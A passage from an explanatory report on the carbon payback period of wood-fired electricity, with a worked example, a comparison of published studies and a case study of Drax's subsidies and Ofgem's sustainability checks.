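The two dates differ because the forest would have kept growing if left uncut. They nearly coincide in an old forest that has little carbon left to gain. On former farmland, the debt can disappear within a year because the land held little carbon to lose, while parity may be more than a century away. *The Burning Question* (Ter-Mikaelian, Colombo and Chen, 2015) points out that wood leaves less greenhouse gas in the air than the fossil fuel would have only after parity. Studies use these terms differently.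 *Weighing the Value of Bioenergy* (Renzelmann, 2026), a Swedish thesis, uses "payback time" for the time the forest takes to recover its own carbon stock, with no credit for replaced fossil fuel.

### The balance in symbols

For a single megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity, the same balance is:

net CO2 after t years = W − F − R(t) + G(t)

W is the CO2 from burning the wood, and F is the fossil CO2 avoided. R(t) is the CO2 that regrowth has reabsorbed by time t, and G(t) is the CO2 that the uncut forest would have absorbed by then. Payback comes when F + R(t) first equals W + G(t). Mitchell and colleagues call this date debt repayment if G(t) is left out and parity if it is included.

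A full calculation also includes the supply-chain emissions of both fuels. An analyst who starts from surveys of forest carbon must leave out W to avoid double counting.

People disagree most about G. Strengers and colleagues object to studies that always compare a harvest with an untouched forest. They argue that where foresters already cut a stand regularly, the right comparison is with the existing regime, and that nobody judges a solar farm on pasture against letting the pasture revert to wilderness. Peng, Searchinger and colleagues do compare harvests with unharvested forest in *The carbon costs of global wood harvests* (2023), because they want to know the cost of harvesting itself. For a decision about an exemption, G should describe the forest as it would be if the exemption ended. Some stands would still be cut for sawmills or paper mills, and others would keep growing.

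### One megawatt-hour from wood

The figures in this example are illustrative and leave out supply-chain emissions. As calculated earlier, a MWh emits about 1,061 kg of CO2 from wood and 896 kg from coal, both at 38% efficiency, and 367 kg from gas. The debt on the first day is therefore 165 kg if the wood replaces coal and 694 kg if it replaces gas. Suppose that after t years the felled stand has recaptured

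R(t) = 1,061 × (1 − exp(−t/50))

kilograms, which is half the carbon after 35 years and 86% after a century. Suppose also that the uncut stand would have stopped growing, so that G is zero. The CO2 still in the air from the wood is then 1,061 × exp(−t/50), and payback comes when this has fallen to F:

t = 50 × ln(1,061 / F)

For coal, the ratio is 1.184 and its natural logarithm is 0.169, so payback takes about 8 years. For gas, the ratio is 2.89 and its natural logarithm is 1.06, so payback takes 53 years.

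If the uncut stand stores a further 3 kg a year, the condition becomes 1,061 × exp(−t/50) + 3t = F, which a spreadsheet can solve by trial. The payback period against coal lengthens to about 10 years. Wood never reaches payback against gas, because the left side falls to a minimum of 443 kg in year 98, still 76 kg too high, and then rises again. This result assumes that the uncut stand keeps gaining 3 kg every year, but real stands gain more slowly as they age. If the uncut stand stopped gaining after 100 years, wood would draw level with gas in about year 138.

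A power station also burns wood every year, and each year's fuel starts a new debt while the older stands regrow. For a plant that generates one MWh a year, adding up the balance to year T (with G at zero again) gives:

cumulative net CO2 = 53,050 × (1 − exp(−T/50)) − F × T

The 53,050 is 1,061 × 50. This total returns to zero after about 17 years against coal and 135 against gas. The plant does better than coal each year from about year 8, but it needs roughly nine more years to clear its accumulated carbon debt. *Carbon costs and benefits of France's biomass energy production targets* has a similar gap in one scenario, where yearly benefits begin in 2035 and the debt takes another ten years to clear. Wood therefore looks better when a study gives the date yearly benefits begin rather than the date the debt is cleared.

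The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Payback against coal (years) | Payback against gas (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 53 |
| Uncut stand would have stored 3 kg more a year | 10 | Never |
| Plant runs every year | 17 | 135 |
| Stand regrows half as fast | 17 | 106 |
| No net regrowth for the first ten years | 18 | 63 |
| Wood plant is 30% efficient | 20 | 65 |
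| Roots and branches, a third of the tree, decay too | 29 | 73 |
| Fuel is branches that would have rotted | Under 1 | 5 |

The table includes a ten-year delay because the smooth curve overstates how much carbon young forests gain. Ter-Mikaelian and colleagues write that carbon stocks usually fall at first after felling, because dead wood releases carbon faster than small trees absorb it. The next two rows draw on *Europe's renewable energy directive poised to harm global forests*, which puts wood's emissions per unit of electricity at 1.5 times those of coal. A 30% efficient plant would give the same ratio here. The paper also estimates that a third or more of each harvested tree stays behind as roots and small branches. The table assumes that this third decays at once, which somewhat overstates wood's early emissions.

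In the last row, loggers have felled the trees for timber, and the branches would otherwise have decayed along the same kind of curve, with 5 in place of 50. That makes G negative, and no regrowth needs to be credited.

The 8-year payback period against coal is close to a best case. Wood and coal emit similar amounts per MWh, so a modest change in the assumptions about wood can double or triple the payback period. The example also implies that each tonne of carbon in wood replaces 0.84 tonnes of carbon in coal, while Mitchell and colleagues consider even 0.8 probably unrealistic. Their average of 0.51 would give a payback period of 34 years.

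Strengers and colleagues sort payback periods into short (up to 15 years), medium (15 to 30), long (30 to 100) and very long. They consider short periods compatible with limiting warming to 2 °C, and very long ones very unlikely to be. Wood from live trees appears in all four classes in the table, even though burning it releases the same emissions in each case.

### What a single figure hides

Until the payback date, burning wood leaves more CO2 in the air than the fossil plant would have, and the extra CO2 warms the planet. Compared with gas, the MWh in the example still has 276 kg of extra CO2 in the air after 25 years. One way to count this warming is to multiply each amount of extra CO2 by the time it stays in the air. H. Damon Matthews, a climate scientist at Concordia University in Canada, finds that tonne-years of carbon storage are proportional to degree-years of avoided warming.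 By the same reasoning, one MWh of wood power makes up for its extra warming relative to gas only after about 135 years. This is the same calculation as for the plant that runs every year.

How much this matters depends on the goal. Strengers and colleagues note that global temperature roughly follows cumulative emissions, so CO2 that trees recapture before temperatures peak has little effect on the peak. That CO2 still does harm while it is in the atmosphere.

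R(t) is a forecast about trees that may not have been planted yet. If a tenth of the carbon never returns, because of fire, beetles or a change of land use, the payback period against gas grows from 53 to 65 years. If more than about a third never returns, payback against gas never occurs. Payback against coal is possible even with larger losses, since regrowth has to take back only 16% of the wood's carbon. But a fire could also kill the uncut stand, and Strengers and colleagues complain that comparisons with unharvested forest sometimes leave this out. A fair calculation applies the same risks to both stands.

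The avoided emissions can shrink too. Suppose utilities would have phased out the coal power evenly over 25 years even without the wood plant. The first MWh still pays back in 8 years, because it replaces coal. A MWh generated in year 15 replaces power that emits only 358 kg, so it takes 54 years to pay back. If the wood plant runs for those 25 years and then closes, it breaks even in year 56, compared with year 17 if coal had stayed the alternative throughout. Peng and colleagues similarly warn that the savings from using wood in buildings could decline or disappear as steel and concrete makers cut their emissions.

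IEA Bioenergy's *Timing of greenhouse gas emissions*, by contrast, warns that a focus on short-term carbon balances may mislead. The example partly supports this. For each MWh of yearly output, the forest's loss cannot exceed 53 tonnes of CO2, while the savings keep growing, and after a century net emissions are 44 tonnes lower than with coal. That result assumes that somebody would otherwise have burned coal for the whole century.

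### Weighting emissions by when they occur

Discounting replaces the payback date with a single quantity of CO2. A kilogram that trees recapture in year t counts as 1/(1 + r)^t of a kilogram emitted now, where r is the yearly discount rate. Peng and colleagues use 4%, reasoning that the damage from a tonne of CO2 stays constant over time and that capital earns a real return of 4%. Renzelmann objects that a financial rate has no defined relation to climate damage. He estimates a median rate of 0.6%, because each later tonne does more harm in a warmer and richer world, which offsets most of the discounting. He adds that the result depends mainly on value judgements.

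At a 4% discount rate, the wood in the example has a net emission of about 705 kg per MWh, which is lower than coal's but higher than gas's. At 0.6%, the figure is about 245 kg, lower than both. If the uncut stand would have stored 3 kg more a year for a century, the figures rise to about 780 and 470 kg, and gas has lower emissions at either rate. The choice of counterfactual can therefore matter more than even a large difference in discount rates.

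Other measures estimate the warming itself. *CO2 emissions from biomass combustion for bioenergy* introduced an index called GWPbio, which compares the warming a kilogram of biogenic CO2 causes before regrowth captures it with the warming from a kilogram of fossil CO2. Over a 100-year horizon, the index is 0.21 for forests felled every 50 years and 0.43 for those felled every 100, according to figures reproduced by the ICCT, a research group on clean transport. Multiplying these values by 1,061 kg gives 223 kg, which is below the figure for gas, and 456 kg, which is above it. The index assumes that the forest regrows completely, and the analyst has to choose the horizon. Another measure, the global temperature change potential, counts only the temperature effect in one chosen year, not the effects in earlier years.

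If a policy has a target date, the simplest measure to report may be the carbon balance in that year. Under the example's original assumptions, a wood-burning plant that starts in 2026 and generates one MWh a year will by 2050 have added about 1.3 tonnes less CO2 to the air than a coal plant would have, and 11.4 tonnes more than a gas plant.

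## Judging the published payback periods

Published payback periods for wood run from less than a year to more than a century, and in some cases payback never occurs. Part of that range reflects physical differences, such as those between burning branches in place of heating oil and burning oak trunks in place of gas. Much of the rest comes from what researchers chose to compare. To judge a figure, a reader needs to know which fuel the wood replaced, how efficient the plant was, what would otherwise have happened to the wood, how much forest the researchers counted, and whether they accounted for how forest owners respond to demand.

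### The fuel replaced and the efficiency of the plant

Walker, Cardellichio and colleagues (2010), in *Biomass Sustainability and Carbon Policy Study*, kept the forest the same and varied the fuel. Massachusetts commissioned the study from the Manomet Center for Conservation Sciences and later changed its law in response. According to *Manomet & Biomass*, a Clean Energy States Alliance presentation of the results, the team ran 88 plots from the state's forest inventory through a US Forest Service growth model. In the baseline, loggers cut each stand for timber as usual. In the biomass case, they also took branches and more whole trees, and the stand then had to regrow to match the more lightly cut one.

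In a scenario with fairly rapid regrowth, payback took 5 years when wood replaced heavy oil for heating and 24 years when it replaced gas. It took 21 years when wood replaced coal for power and more than 90 when it replaced gas. Payback took longer when the initial debt was larger. Wood boilers are nearly as efficient as oil boilers, so only 2% to 8% of the wood's emissions were additional to what the oil would have emitted. The excess was 31% against coal power and 66% against gas power.

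The team also added up emissions over 40 years of operation. By 2050, after subtracting the carbon absorbed by regrowth, a wood plant that replaced coal power would have emitted about 3% more than the coal plant, even though the payback period for each year's fuel is 21 years.

Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga (2018), in *Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?*, also compared wood with coal power, but their payback periods after clear-cutting are 44 to 104 years. Some of the difference comes from their assumptions about power plants and fuel processing. They assumed that a wood plant turns 25% of its fuel's heat into electricity and a coal plant 35%. They also assumed that making pellets loses 27% of the wood's energy, mostly because producers burn some of the wood for drying, while the equivalent loss for coal is 11%. Under these assumptions, wood emits about 1.84 times as much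 CO2 as coal for the same electricity. Walker and colleagues' 31% excess implies a ratio of 1.45, and the ratio in the previous section's worked example was 1.18.

With that example's regrowth curve, the three ratios give payback periods of 8, 19 and 31 years for the same forest. If the wood plant were as efficient as the coal plant, the other assumptions of Sterman and colleagues would give a ratio of 1.32 and a payback period of 14 years. A large coal unit converted to pellets can run at well above 25% efficiency, so anyone judging such a plant should recalculate the published payback period with the plant's real efficiency.

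The wood may also not replace any fossil fuel. Jasinevičius, Jonsson and colleagues point out in *The quest for sustainable forest bioenergy* that EU countries have binding renewable energy targets, so without wood they would more likely build other renewables than burn more coal. Wood has no payback period when compared with wind or solar power, because it avoids no emissions that could offset its carbon debt. The article calls using a fossil comparator a value choice. That seems too strong, since what a country would have built instead is a question of fact, though a hard one.

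### Fast and slow forests

Sterman and colleagues fitted a carbon model to published growth curves for eight types of forest in the eastern United States. They simulated burning enough pellets in a single year to supply one exajoule of electricity, and assumed the land would regrow without fire, disease or further felling. For oak and hickory forest in the south-central states, payback took 52 years if loggers thinned the stand by removing a quarter of the biomass, and 82 years if they clear-cut it. Clear-cutting, however, needed only about a quarter as much land.

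Existing pine plantations had a payback period of about 12 years. Managed pine reaches its maximum biomass after about three decades, while the hardwoods are still growing after a century. But felling hardwoods and planting pine in their place made the result worse. A single conversion never reached payback, because the pines grow faster at first but level off at about 130 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with 211 for the oak and hickory.

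Nine researchers from industry, universities and a US national laboratory called many of these assumptions unrealistic in *Comment on ‘Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?’* (Prisley, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2018). They noted that forests in the southern US have been absorbing carbon for a century and that foresters thin and replant their plantations. In *Reply to comment on ‘Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?’*, Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga (2018) reran the model with the converted plantation thinned twice and replanted every 30 years. These changes shortened its payback period to about 70 years when wood replaced coal, but the period was still longer than 120 years when wood replaced gas.

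As in the worked example, the payback period was longer when the forest was still growing. It rose from 82 to 95 years when the oak and hickory forest was felled at 75% of its mature biomass. The growth of southern forests, which the critics had treated as a point in favour of the fuel, is one only if the demand for wood helps to cause that growth.

### Residue or roundwood

Booth (2018) reports in *Not carbon neutral* that researchers on both sides agree that residues should be credited with the emissions they would have released anyway, so the result depends mainly on how fast the residues decay. Booth modelled a user who burns one tonne of pellets made from logging residues every year. Half the material would have rotted in under 5 years at the faster decay rate and in 23 years at the slower one.

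After ten years, the user has caused 25 tonnes of CO2 emissions from burning, manufacture and transport. Of that, 14 to 20 tonnes (55% to 79%) is additional to what decay would have released. By year 40, the additional share falls to between 26% and 54%. If the pellets come from whole trees, Booth estimates that net emissions at year 40 may be ten times higher.

Booth gives no credit for the fossil fuel that the pellets replace, so these percentages are not payback periods. The previous section's example, which leaves out the supply chain, gives residues payback periods of about 1 and 6 years against coal, and 7 and 35 years against gas, at its two decay rates. Burning the same branches can therefore add CO2 for decades and still do better than burning coal almost at once.

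The UK energy department found a similar split. Anna Stephenson and David MacKay, the department's chief scientist, built a calculator that included changes in forest carbon, which the official method for renewable energy left out. *Life Cycle Impacts of Biomass Electricity in 2020* (Stephenson and MacKay, 2014) reported emissions per unit of electricity over 40 and 100 years instead of payback periods. It found that North American wood could supply British demand at under 200 kg of CO2 equivalent per megawatt-hour, but that other sources of wood were worse than coal, although the official method would have put them under 200 kg as well.

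Drax welcomed the report but described its scenarios as ranging "from the believable to the implausible". The criticism is fair, since the calculator estimates what a practice would emit without estimating how common the practice is. The department later commissioned Ricardo Energy & Environment's *Use of North American woody biomass in UK electricity generation* (2016) to assess the high-carbon scenarios. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2015), a campaign group, ran the calculator for three pellet mills in North Carolina and Virginia and found that emissions from additional hardwood harvests would exceed the UK's standard. The result holds if the harvests are additional, which the calculator takes as an input.

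*The use of woody biomass for energy production in the EU* (Camia, Giuntoli and colleagues, 2021), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), sorts wood fuels by 24 practices in three groups: collecting logging residues, planting trees on open land, and converting natural forest to plantations. It rates each practice for its risk to ecosystems and for its payback period, which ranges from "short-term" (at most one or two decades) to a century or never.

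Burning twigs and branches scored well on carbon and did little harm to wildlife if foresters left enough of them behind. Burning thick dead wood and stumps mostly scored badly for both carbon and wildlife, because they decay slowly and shelter many species. Mixed planting on former farmland did well on both measures, while converting natural forest to plantations did badly on both. In the journal version, Jasinevičius and colleagues count eight of the 24 as bad for both climate and ecosystems.

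Press accounts of the JRC report differed so much that they could have described different documents:

- WWF's *Most forest biomass worse for climate than fossil fuels* (2021) reported harm to climate, biodiversity or both in 23 of the 24 cases.
- Fern's *New European Commission research reveals bioenergy’s bleak impact on forests* (2021) counted two practices as neutral or positive.
- The trade press ran Biofuels Digest's *JRC report shows sustainability of wood biomass energy* (2021).

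WWF's count is hard to reconcile with the JRC's text, which describes several practices as good for the climate with little or no harm to ecosystems. A count of the 24 cases also can't show what share of Europe's wood fuel is harmful. Camia and colleagues chose practices that might supply extra wood in future, without claiming these were the most likely ones. They made no new carbon calculations and relied largely on a 2014 review. The 24 cases leave out industrial by-products and used wood, which make up about half of the wood the EU burns for energy. They also leave out simply felling more trees, because the 2014 review had already found long payback periods for it.

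### One stand or a whole landscape

The shortest published periods come from studies of whole landscapes. Jonker, Junginger and Faaij (2014), in *Carbon payback period and carbon offset parity point of wood pellet production*, modelled pine plantations in the US South-East at three levels of management intensity. Payback took up to 27 years when they followed a single stand from the day of felling, but less than one year when they counted a whole landscape, where owners fell some stands each year while the others grow. For the landscape, they concluded that carbon debt was practically absent.

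They also compared the plantations with a forest that nobody harvests. If pellets replaced coal in an average power plant, the plantations matched the unharvested forest's carbon balance after 12 to 46 years. The pines and the model were the same, so the increase from under one year comes from the change in comparison.

Suppose a landscape has 30 equal stands, one of which reaches 30 years old each year. Every stand absorbs 10 tonnes of CO2 a year, and each year the owner fells the oldest one for fuel. Over a year the landscape gains 300 tonnes through growth and loses 300 through felling, so its stock does not change and there seems to be no debt. If the owner had felled nothing, the landscape would have held 300 tonnes more at the end of the year, which is the amount missing from the felled stand. The debt is therefore the same whether we count one stand or all 30. It seems to disappear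 because the calculation compares the landscape with its own past instead of with the same landscape without the harvest.

Cowie, Berndes and colleagues (2021) make the fullest case against assessing bioenergy one stand at a time, in *Applying a science-based systems perspective to dispel misconceptions about climate effects of forest bioenergy*. Foresters plan harvests across a whole estate, and demand for fuel can change how they thin, fertilise and replant stands not yet due for harvest. A study of one stand misses these effects. Cowie and colleagues add that its result depends on when the accounting starts. Starting at felling puts the emissions before the regrowth, while starting at planting counts the carbon the trees absorb before they are burned, so no carbon debt arises.

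They are right that the landscape is the better unit, as long as the comparison is with the same landscape without bioenergy. Their argument about when to start the clock is weaker. For a forest that already exists, a decision made today cannot affect past growth, so the clock has to start now. Starting at planting makes sense if somebody planted the trees in order to sell fuel. Sterman and colleagues accept this for new forest on open land, where carbon uptake comes before the emissions.

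Dwivedi (2014), in *Potential greenhouse gas benefits of transatlantic wood pellet trade*, found that burning pellets shipped from the southern US to Britain cut greenhouse gas emissions by 50% to 68% compared with British fossil electricity. The study covered 930 combinations of feedstock, plantation management, felling age and power plant size. Every combination assumed that the plantation would regrow, and Booth lists the study among those whose quick benefits depend on replanting straight after harvest. Comparing the combinations shows how sensitive the savings are to the inputs that varied, but does not test the assumption of regrowth.

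Assuming that regrowth across a landscape balances harvest is also unrealistic for an expanding industry. Sterman and colleagues simulated US pellet energy growing tenfold by 2050 and then staying constant, using wood from clear-cut oak and hickory. Each year's harvest added more carbon debt than regrowth on earlier stands had removed. Atmospheric CO2 kept rising for 56 years after the growth stopped, and took 144 years to fall below the level with continued coal use.

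### Whether demand makes forests grow

Economists who study forests often reach more favourable results, because in their models owners respond to prices. Demand for pellets raises the price of wood, and some owners then plant trees on farmland, manage their stands more intensively or decide against selling land to developers. If the response is large enough, the region has more forest carbon than it would have without the pellet mills. Wang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2015) included such responses in *Carbon savings with transatlantic trade in pellets* and estimated that electricity from southern US pellets emits 74% to 85% less greenhouse gas than electricity from coal.

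In their reply to Prisley and colleagues, Sterman and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Owners can meet new demand at once by felling existing trees earlier, which keeps the price from rising enough to pay for planting. Planting costs money now and earns it back decades later, so owners will wait until they trust the higher price to last. If power stations buy less coal, its price falls and others may burn more of it. A model that includes new planting by landowners but leaves out this extra coal burning will be biased in favour of wood. Sterman and colleagues modelled neither response, so their own figures don't settle the matter.

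Jasinevičius and colleagues report no strong evidence that bioenergy has led anyone to plant new forest. They find that it has probably increased the collection of logging residues in Canada and Sweden and may partly explain the conversion of semi-natural forest to plantations in the US South-East.

Forest inventories around the pellet mills are more favourable to the industry. Aguilar, Mirzaee and colleagues (2020), in *Expansion of US wood pellet industry points to positive trends but the need for continued monitoring*, used more than 38,000 inventory plots around 123 mills in the eastern US. Where large mills had operated longer, live trees held more carbon and there were fewer standing dead trees. In the coastal South-East, which supplies Europe, each year of operation was also associated with fewer live trees and less soil carbon than elsewhere.

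A correlation of this kind could arise because companies build mills where trees are already growing well. Aguilar, Sudekum and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Impacts of the US southeast wood pellet industry on local forest carbon stocks* by matching plots near mills with similar plots farther away and comparing how the two groups changed between 2000 and 2019. Live trees near the mills gained carbon relative to the matched plots. They found no net loss of carbon, although there were signs of lower soil carbon and of effects beyond the mills' usual buying area.

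This is the best evidence for the defenders, because it uses real forests to estimate what would have happened without the pellet mills. Taken at face value, it implies a payback period close to zero for those mills in those years. But owners also cut trees on the comparison plots, for timber and paper. If pellet mills took wood that a closing paper mill no longer bought, the plots would show no loss, even though the trees might have kept growing without the pellet mills. Plots near a pellet mill also can't show whether sawmills and paper mills that lost wood to it bought replacements from another region.

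The same dispute exists at a global scale. Peng and colleagues estimate that all wood harvests, for timber and paper as well as fuel, emit 3.5 to 4.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from 2010 to 2050, compared with no harvesting. The economist Brent Sohngen of Ohio State University rejects the figure in *Why global wood harvests aren’t emitting 3.5 to 4.2 Gt CO2* (2023) because he doubts that the no-harvest case is a genuine counterfactual. He argues that if nobody could sell wood, many owners would not keep their land as forest, so assuming growth on the existing forest area overstates how much growth there would have been.

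Peng and colleagues criticize the opposite practice of crediting harvests with all forest growth. One of them, Richard Waite, notes in World Resources Institute's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Global Wood Harvests are Vastly Undercounted* that such accounts make wood from temperate countries look harmless and tropical wood harmful. The main reason is that Europe, the US and China cleared more of their forests in the past, and those forests are now growing back. This repeats the baseline error on a global scale. Pointing it out does not answer Sohngen's objection, since some of today's forest exists only because people expected to sell its wood.

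### How much of the spread comes from method

The table shows how little the best-known results have in common. Some are not payback periods at all.

| Study | Wood | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | Branches and extra trees, Massachusetts | Usual timber harvest, plus oil, coal or gas | 5 to over 90 years |
| Sterman and colleagues | Clear-cut forests, eastern US | Mature forest left standing, plus coal | 44 to 104 years; about 12 for existing pine plantations |
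| Jonker and colleagues | Pine plantations, US South-East | Forest's own earlier stock, plus fossil power | Under 1 to 27 years |
| Jonker and colleagues | The same plantations | Unharvested forest, plus coal | 12 to 46 years |
| Booth | Pellets from logging residues | Decay in the forest, no fossil fuel | 55% to 79% of emissions additional after 10 years |
| Stephenson and MacKay | North American wood | Various fates of wood and land | Under 200 kg per MWh to more than coal |
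| Camia and colleagues | 24 forestry practices | Practice not carried out, plus fossil fuel | Under two decades to never |
| Wang and colleagues | Southern US pellets | Market without pellet demand, plus coal | 74% to 85% below coal |
| Peng and colleagues | All wood harvested worldwide | No harvest | 3.5 to 4.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year |

Two reviews have tried to separate the effect of a study's method from the effect of the forest it examined. In *A global meta-analysis of forest bioenergy greenhouse gas emission accounting studies*, Buchholz, Hurteau and colleagues (2016) compared 59 studies to find which features best predicted the length of the payback period. The strongest predictor was whether the researchers had modelled wildfire, ahead of the type of wood and the choice of baseline. Some of this may reflect geography, since researchers are more likely to model fire where forests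 often burn. Even so, a reader can check whether a study includes fire in the harvested stand, the unharvested one, both or neither.

In *Carbon debt and payback time*, Bentsen (2017) found that payback periods for apparently comparable cases differed by up to 200 years. Assumptions about method explained the results better than assumptions about the ecosystem or its management. Bentsen concluded that the concept of carbon debt was inadequate for guiding policy.

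That conclusion goes further than the finding supports. If two studies differ because one compares wood with coal and the other with gas, a regulator who knows which fuel would otherwise be burned can discard one. For pine plantations in the US South-East, the reply by Sterman and colleagues, who criticise the fuel, gives existing plantations a payback period of 4 to 12 years. Jonker and colleagues, who are more favourable, get 12 to 46 years against unharvested forest. The critics' figure is shorter largely because their model starts from a plantation that has stopped gaining carbon, while in the other model an unharvested plantation keeps growing. The two groups disagree much less about pine trees than their conclusions suggest.

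### Disputes about facts and disputes about the question

Better data could settle several of these disagreements. Engineers can measure a plant's efficiency, and ecologists can measure how fast branches rot in Georgia or Finland. Whether owners plant more when pellet prices rise is also a factual question, although it takes decades to answer. The effect of timing on temperature is a factual question too. Prisley and colleagues, like Strengers and colleagues, argued that timing hardly affects peak warming. Sterman and colleagues tested this in their climate model by adding 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from 2020 to 2040 and removing the same amount over the next 20 years. Temperature stayed above the baseline until 2100, though by then the difference was slight.

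The dispute over how much that temporary warming matters is partly about values. EASAC, the European academies' advisory body, argues in *Climate impact of woody biomass* (2021) that the urgency of the climate crisis strengthens the case for short payback periods. Cowie and colleagues reply that a focus on near-term emissions can make long-term goals harder to reach, for instance by delaying the replacement of fossil fuels. The discount rates compared in the previous section put numbers on the same disagreement. Camia and colleagues say that more research will not resolve differences in values.

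The choice of baseline usually follows from the decision being made, though it often looks like a matter of values. A landowner deciding whether to thin one stand needs a baseline for that stand. A government deciding whether to keep counting wood burning as zero needs the baseline described earlier, which is the forest and the power supply as they would be without the exemption. None of the studies in the table modelled exactly that baseline.

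The two camps agree about more kinds of wood fuel than you would expect from their headlines. Both accept sawdust that has no other buyer, and fine branches that would soon rot or be burned on site by loggers, as long as enough stays behind for soil and wildlife. Both also accept wood from new forest on former farmland, if the planting would not have happened otherwise and does not push farming onto other forest. Neither defends turning old-growth forest into plantations for fuel or burning high-quality trunks from slow-growing forests.

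They disagree about the wood in between, which consists of pulpwood, thinnings and small or crooked trees from managed forests. In 2016, according to industry data that Booth cites, pulpwood made up about 56% of the raw material for US pellets, mill residues 42% and logging residues 1%. Most of that pulpwood was softwood. If it came from existing pine plantations, its payback period against coal could range from under a year to 46 years, depending on what the owners would otherwise have done with the trees.

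## Checking what a plant burns: the case of Drax

Pellets made from sawmill waste, plantation pine and old natural forest look much alike, so a regulator who wants to treat them differently has to find out where each load came from. Drax Power Station in Yorkshire, which began converting from coal to wood in 2012, is the largest test of whether regulators can do this.

### Thirteen million tonnes and a 99% cut

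Drax emitted more than 13 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, according to *Response to Drax's written evidence to the Environmental Audit Committee* (2026), a briefing by the campaign groups Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees that cites the energy think tank Ember. Ember's *Drax power station's carbon emissions hit a new high in 2025* (2026) reports that emissions rose to a record in 2025. At 1.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of pellets, the 2024 figure implies that the station burned about 7.6 million tonnes of wood, roughly three quarters of the 10.35 million tonnes that the whole UK will use in 2026, according to a forecast in Biomass Magazine. More than 99% of the 2025 fuel came from abroad: 86.7% from the United States and Canada, and 13.2% from continental Europe, mainly Latvia.

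Consumers paid Drax £999 million in subsidies through their electricity bills in 2025, or about £13 per household, according to Ember's *£1bn but falling* (2026). Three of the station's four units received £728 million under the Renewables Obligation, which makes electricity suppliers buy certificates from renewable generators. The fourth received £271 million under a contract for difference (CfD), which guarantees a generator a fixed price and has consumers pay the difference when the market price is lower. Because wood is zero-rated, Drax also pays nothing in the UK carbon market for the CO2 from burning it, whereas a fossil-fuel plant emitting 13 million tonnes a year would pay £650 million at an assumed £50 per allowance.

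According to Drax's *Government support for low-carbon dispatchable generation from 2027*, the company's reported generation emissions have fallen by approximately 99% since 2012, but the reported total leaves out biogenic CO2.

Suppose a station once emitted 20 million tonnes of CO2 a year from coal, and now emits 13 million from wood and 0.2 million from fossil fuels. Its reported emissions have fallen by 99%, but the CO2 leaving its chimney has fallen by only 34%. Ember ranks sites by the CO2 leaving the chimney, whatever the fuel, and on that measure Drax has been the UK's largest emitter for eleven years running. The 99% fall and the ranking are both accurate, but neither measures the effect on the climate, because both would be the same whether the wood came from ancient forest or was all sawdust.

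### How a load of pellets gets approved

Drax's subsidy depends on two sets of criteria, which the National Audit Office's *The government's support for biomass* (2024) describes. The land criteria require suppliers to follow the law of the country where the wood grew when harvesting it, respect land rights, and protect wildlife, soil, water and air. At least 70% of the wood a station burns each month must meet them. The greenhouse gas criteria limit emissions from growing, harvesting, processing and transporting the fuel to 55.6 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule of electricity, or 200 kg per megawatt-hour (MWh). This limit excludes the CO2 from burning the wood.

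A legality test is easy to pass where the law requires little. Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees point out that most American pellets come from privately owned land and that most US states do not regulate how owners manage their forests.

A Louisiana mill that makes pellets for Drax will probably hold a certificate from a private scheme such as the Forest Stewardship Council or the Sustainable Biomass Program. Drax can rely on the certificate or assemble its own evidence to show that the pellets meet the UK criteria. Ofgem, the energy regulator that administers the subsidy, compared several schemes' written standards with those criteria and found only one sufficient by itself. Ofgem did not examine how the schemes work in the forest. The biomass industry set up the Sustainable Biomass Program, and executives from producers including Drax have served on its board.

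In a monthly return, Drax tells Ofgem whether the consignment met the land criteria and what its supply-chain emissions were. Drax sends no evidence with the return but must keep it for an independent auditor, which Drax appoints and which reports once a year. The auditor examines the company's systems, the quality of its data, how often it takes samples, and its controls against fraud and error. The law requires only "limited assurance", which means the auditor has found nothing to suggest the information is wrong. Ofgem checks that the report meets this standard. It can withhold or revoke certificates if the report falls short or if the report's fuel data contradict the monthly returns.

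Ofgem also audits some generators itself. These audits cover how a station measures and samples its fuel, including the quantity, energy content and contaminants, but they do not focus on sustainability.

Separately, Drax files "profiling data" each year on where the wood grew, what kind of forest it came from and how foresters manage that forest. The trouble began with these data, which do not affect the subsidy and which neither Ofgem nor the annual auditor has to verify.

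### Wood from old Canadian forests

In 2022 the BBC programme *Panorama* reported that Drax was felling primary forest in British Columbia, meaning natural forest with little sign of human disturbance. Drax said one such forest could not count as primary because it was near a logging road. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on internal emails in which the company acknowledged that it had probably burned wood from old Canadian forests. In November 2025 the campaign group Stand.earth said Drax had kept taking such wood in 2024 and probably 2025, including trees 250 years old. Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees cite all these reports to dispute the company's claim that it has fully met the UK criteria for five years.

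Ofgem investigated Drax from May 2023 to August 2024 and concluded that it lacked adequate controls over its data. The company had misreported its profiling data for the year to March 2022, and could not support what it had reported about forest type and sawlogs (trunks good enough for timber) in its Canadian consignments. Ofgem found two breaches of the rules, but no evidence that Drax had misreported deliberately or received certificates incorrectly. Drax accepted the findings, paid £25 million into a redress fund, and agreed to refile the data and commission an independent audit.

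City AM's *Drax* reported that Will Gardiner, the company's chief executive, welcomed the lack of evidence that its wood had failed the sustainability criteria. Drax also said that consumers had not been harmed, and that Pinnacle, the Canadian pellet producer it bought in April 2021, had supplied about 14% of the station's wood in the year under investigation.

That 14% helps explain why the subsidy was safe. If every pellet from Pinnacle had failed the land criteria and all the other wood had passed, 86% of the year's fuel would still have qualified, well above the 70% required each month. The rules also did not ban wood from primary forest outright. Ofgem could therefore find that Drax received the correct subsidy even if the journalists were right about the trees.

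### Doubts about the checks

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in January 2024 that nobody in government had evaluated whether the checks worked. Ofgem said it had applied the rules Parliament set and that their effectiveness was outside its remit. The energy department considered the arrangements proportionate, given the long supply chains. The auditors replied that without an evaluation, the government could not show that the arrangements were adequate. For a separate heat subsidy, Ofgem estimated that 0.7% of payments in 2022–23 were made in error. It has no such estimate for sustainability failures at power stations, and its random audits would not produce one.

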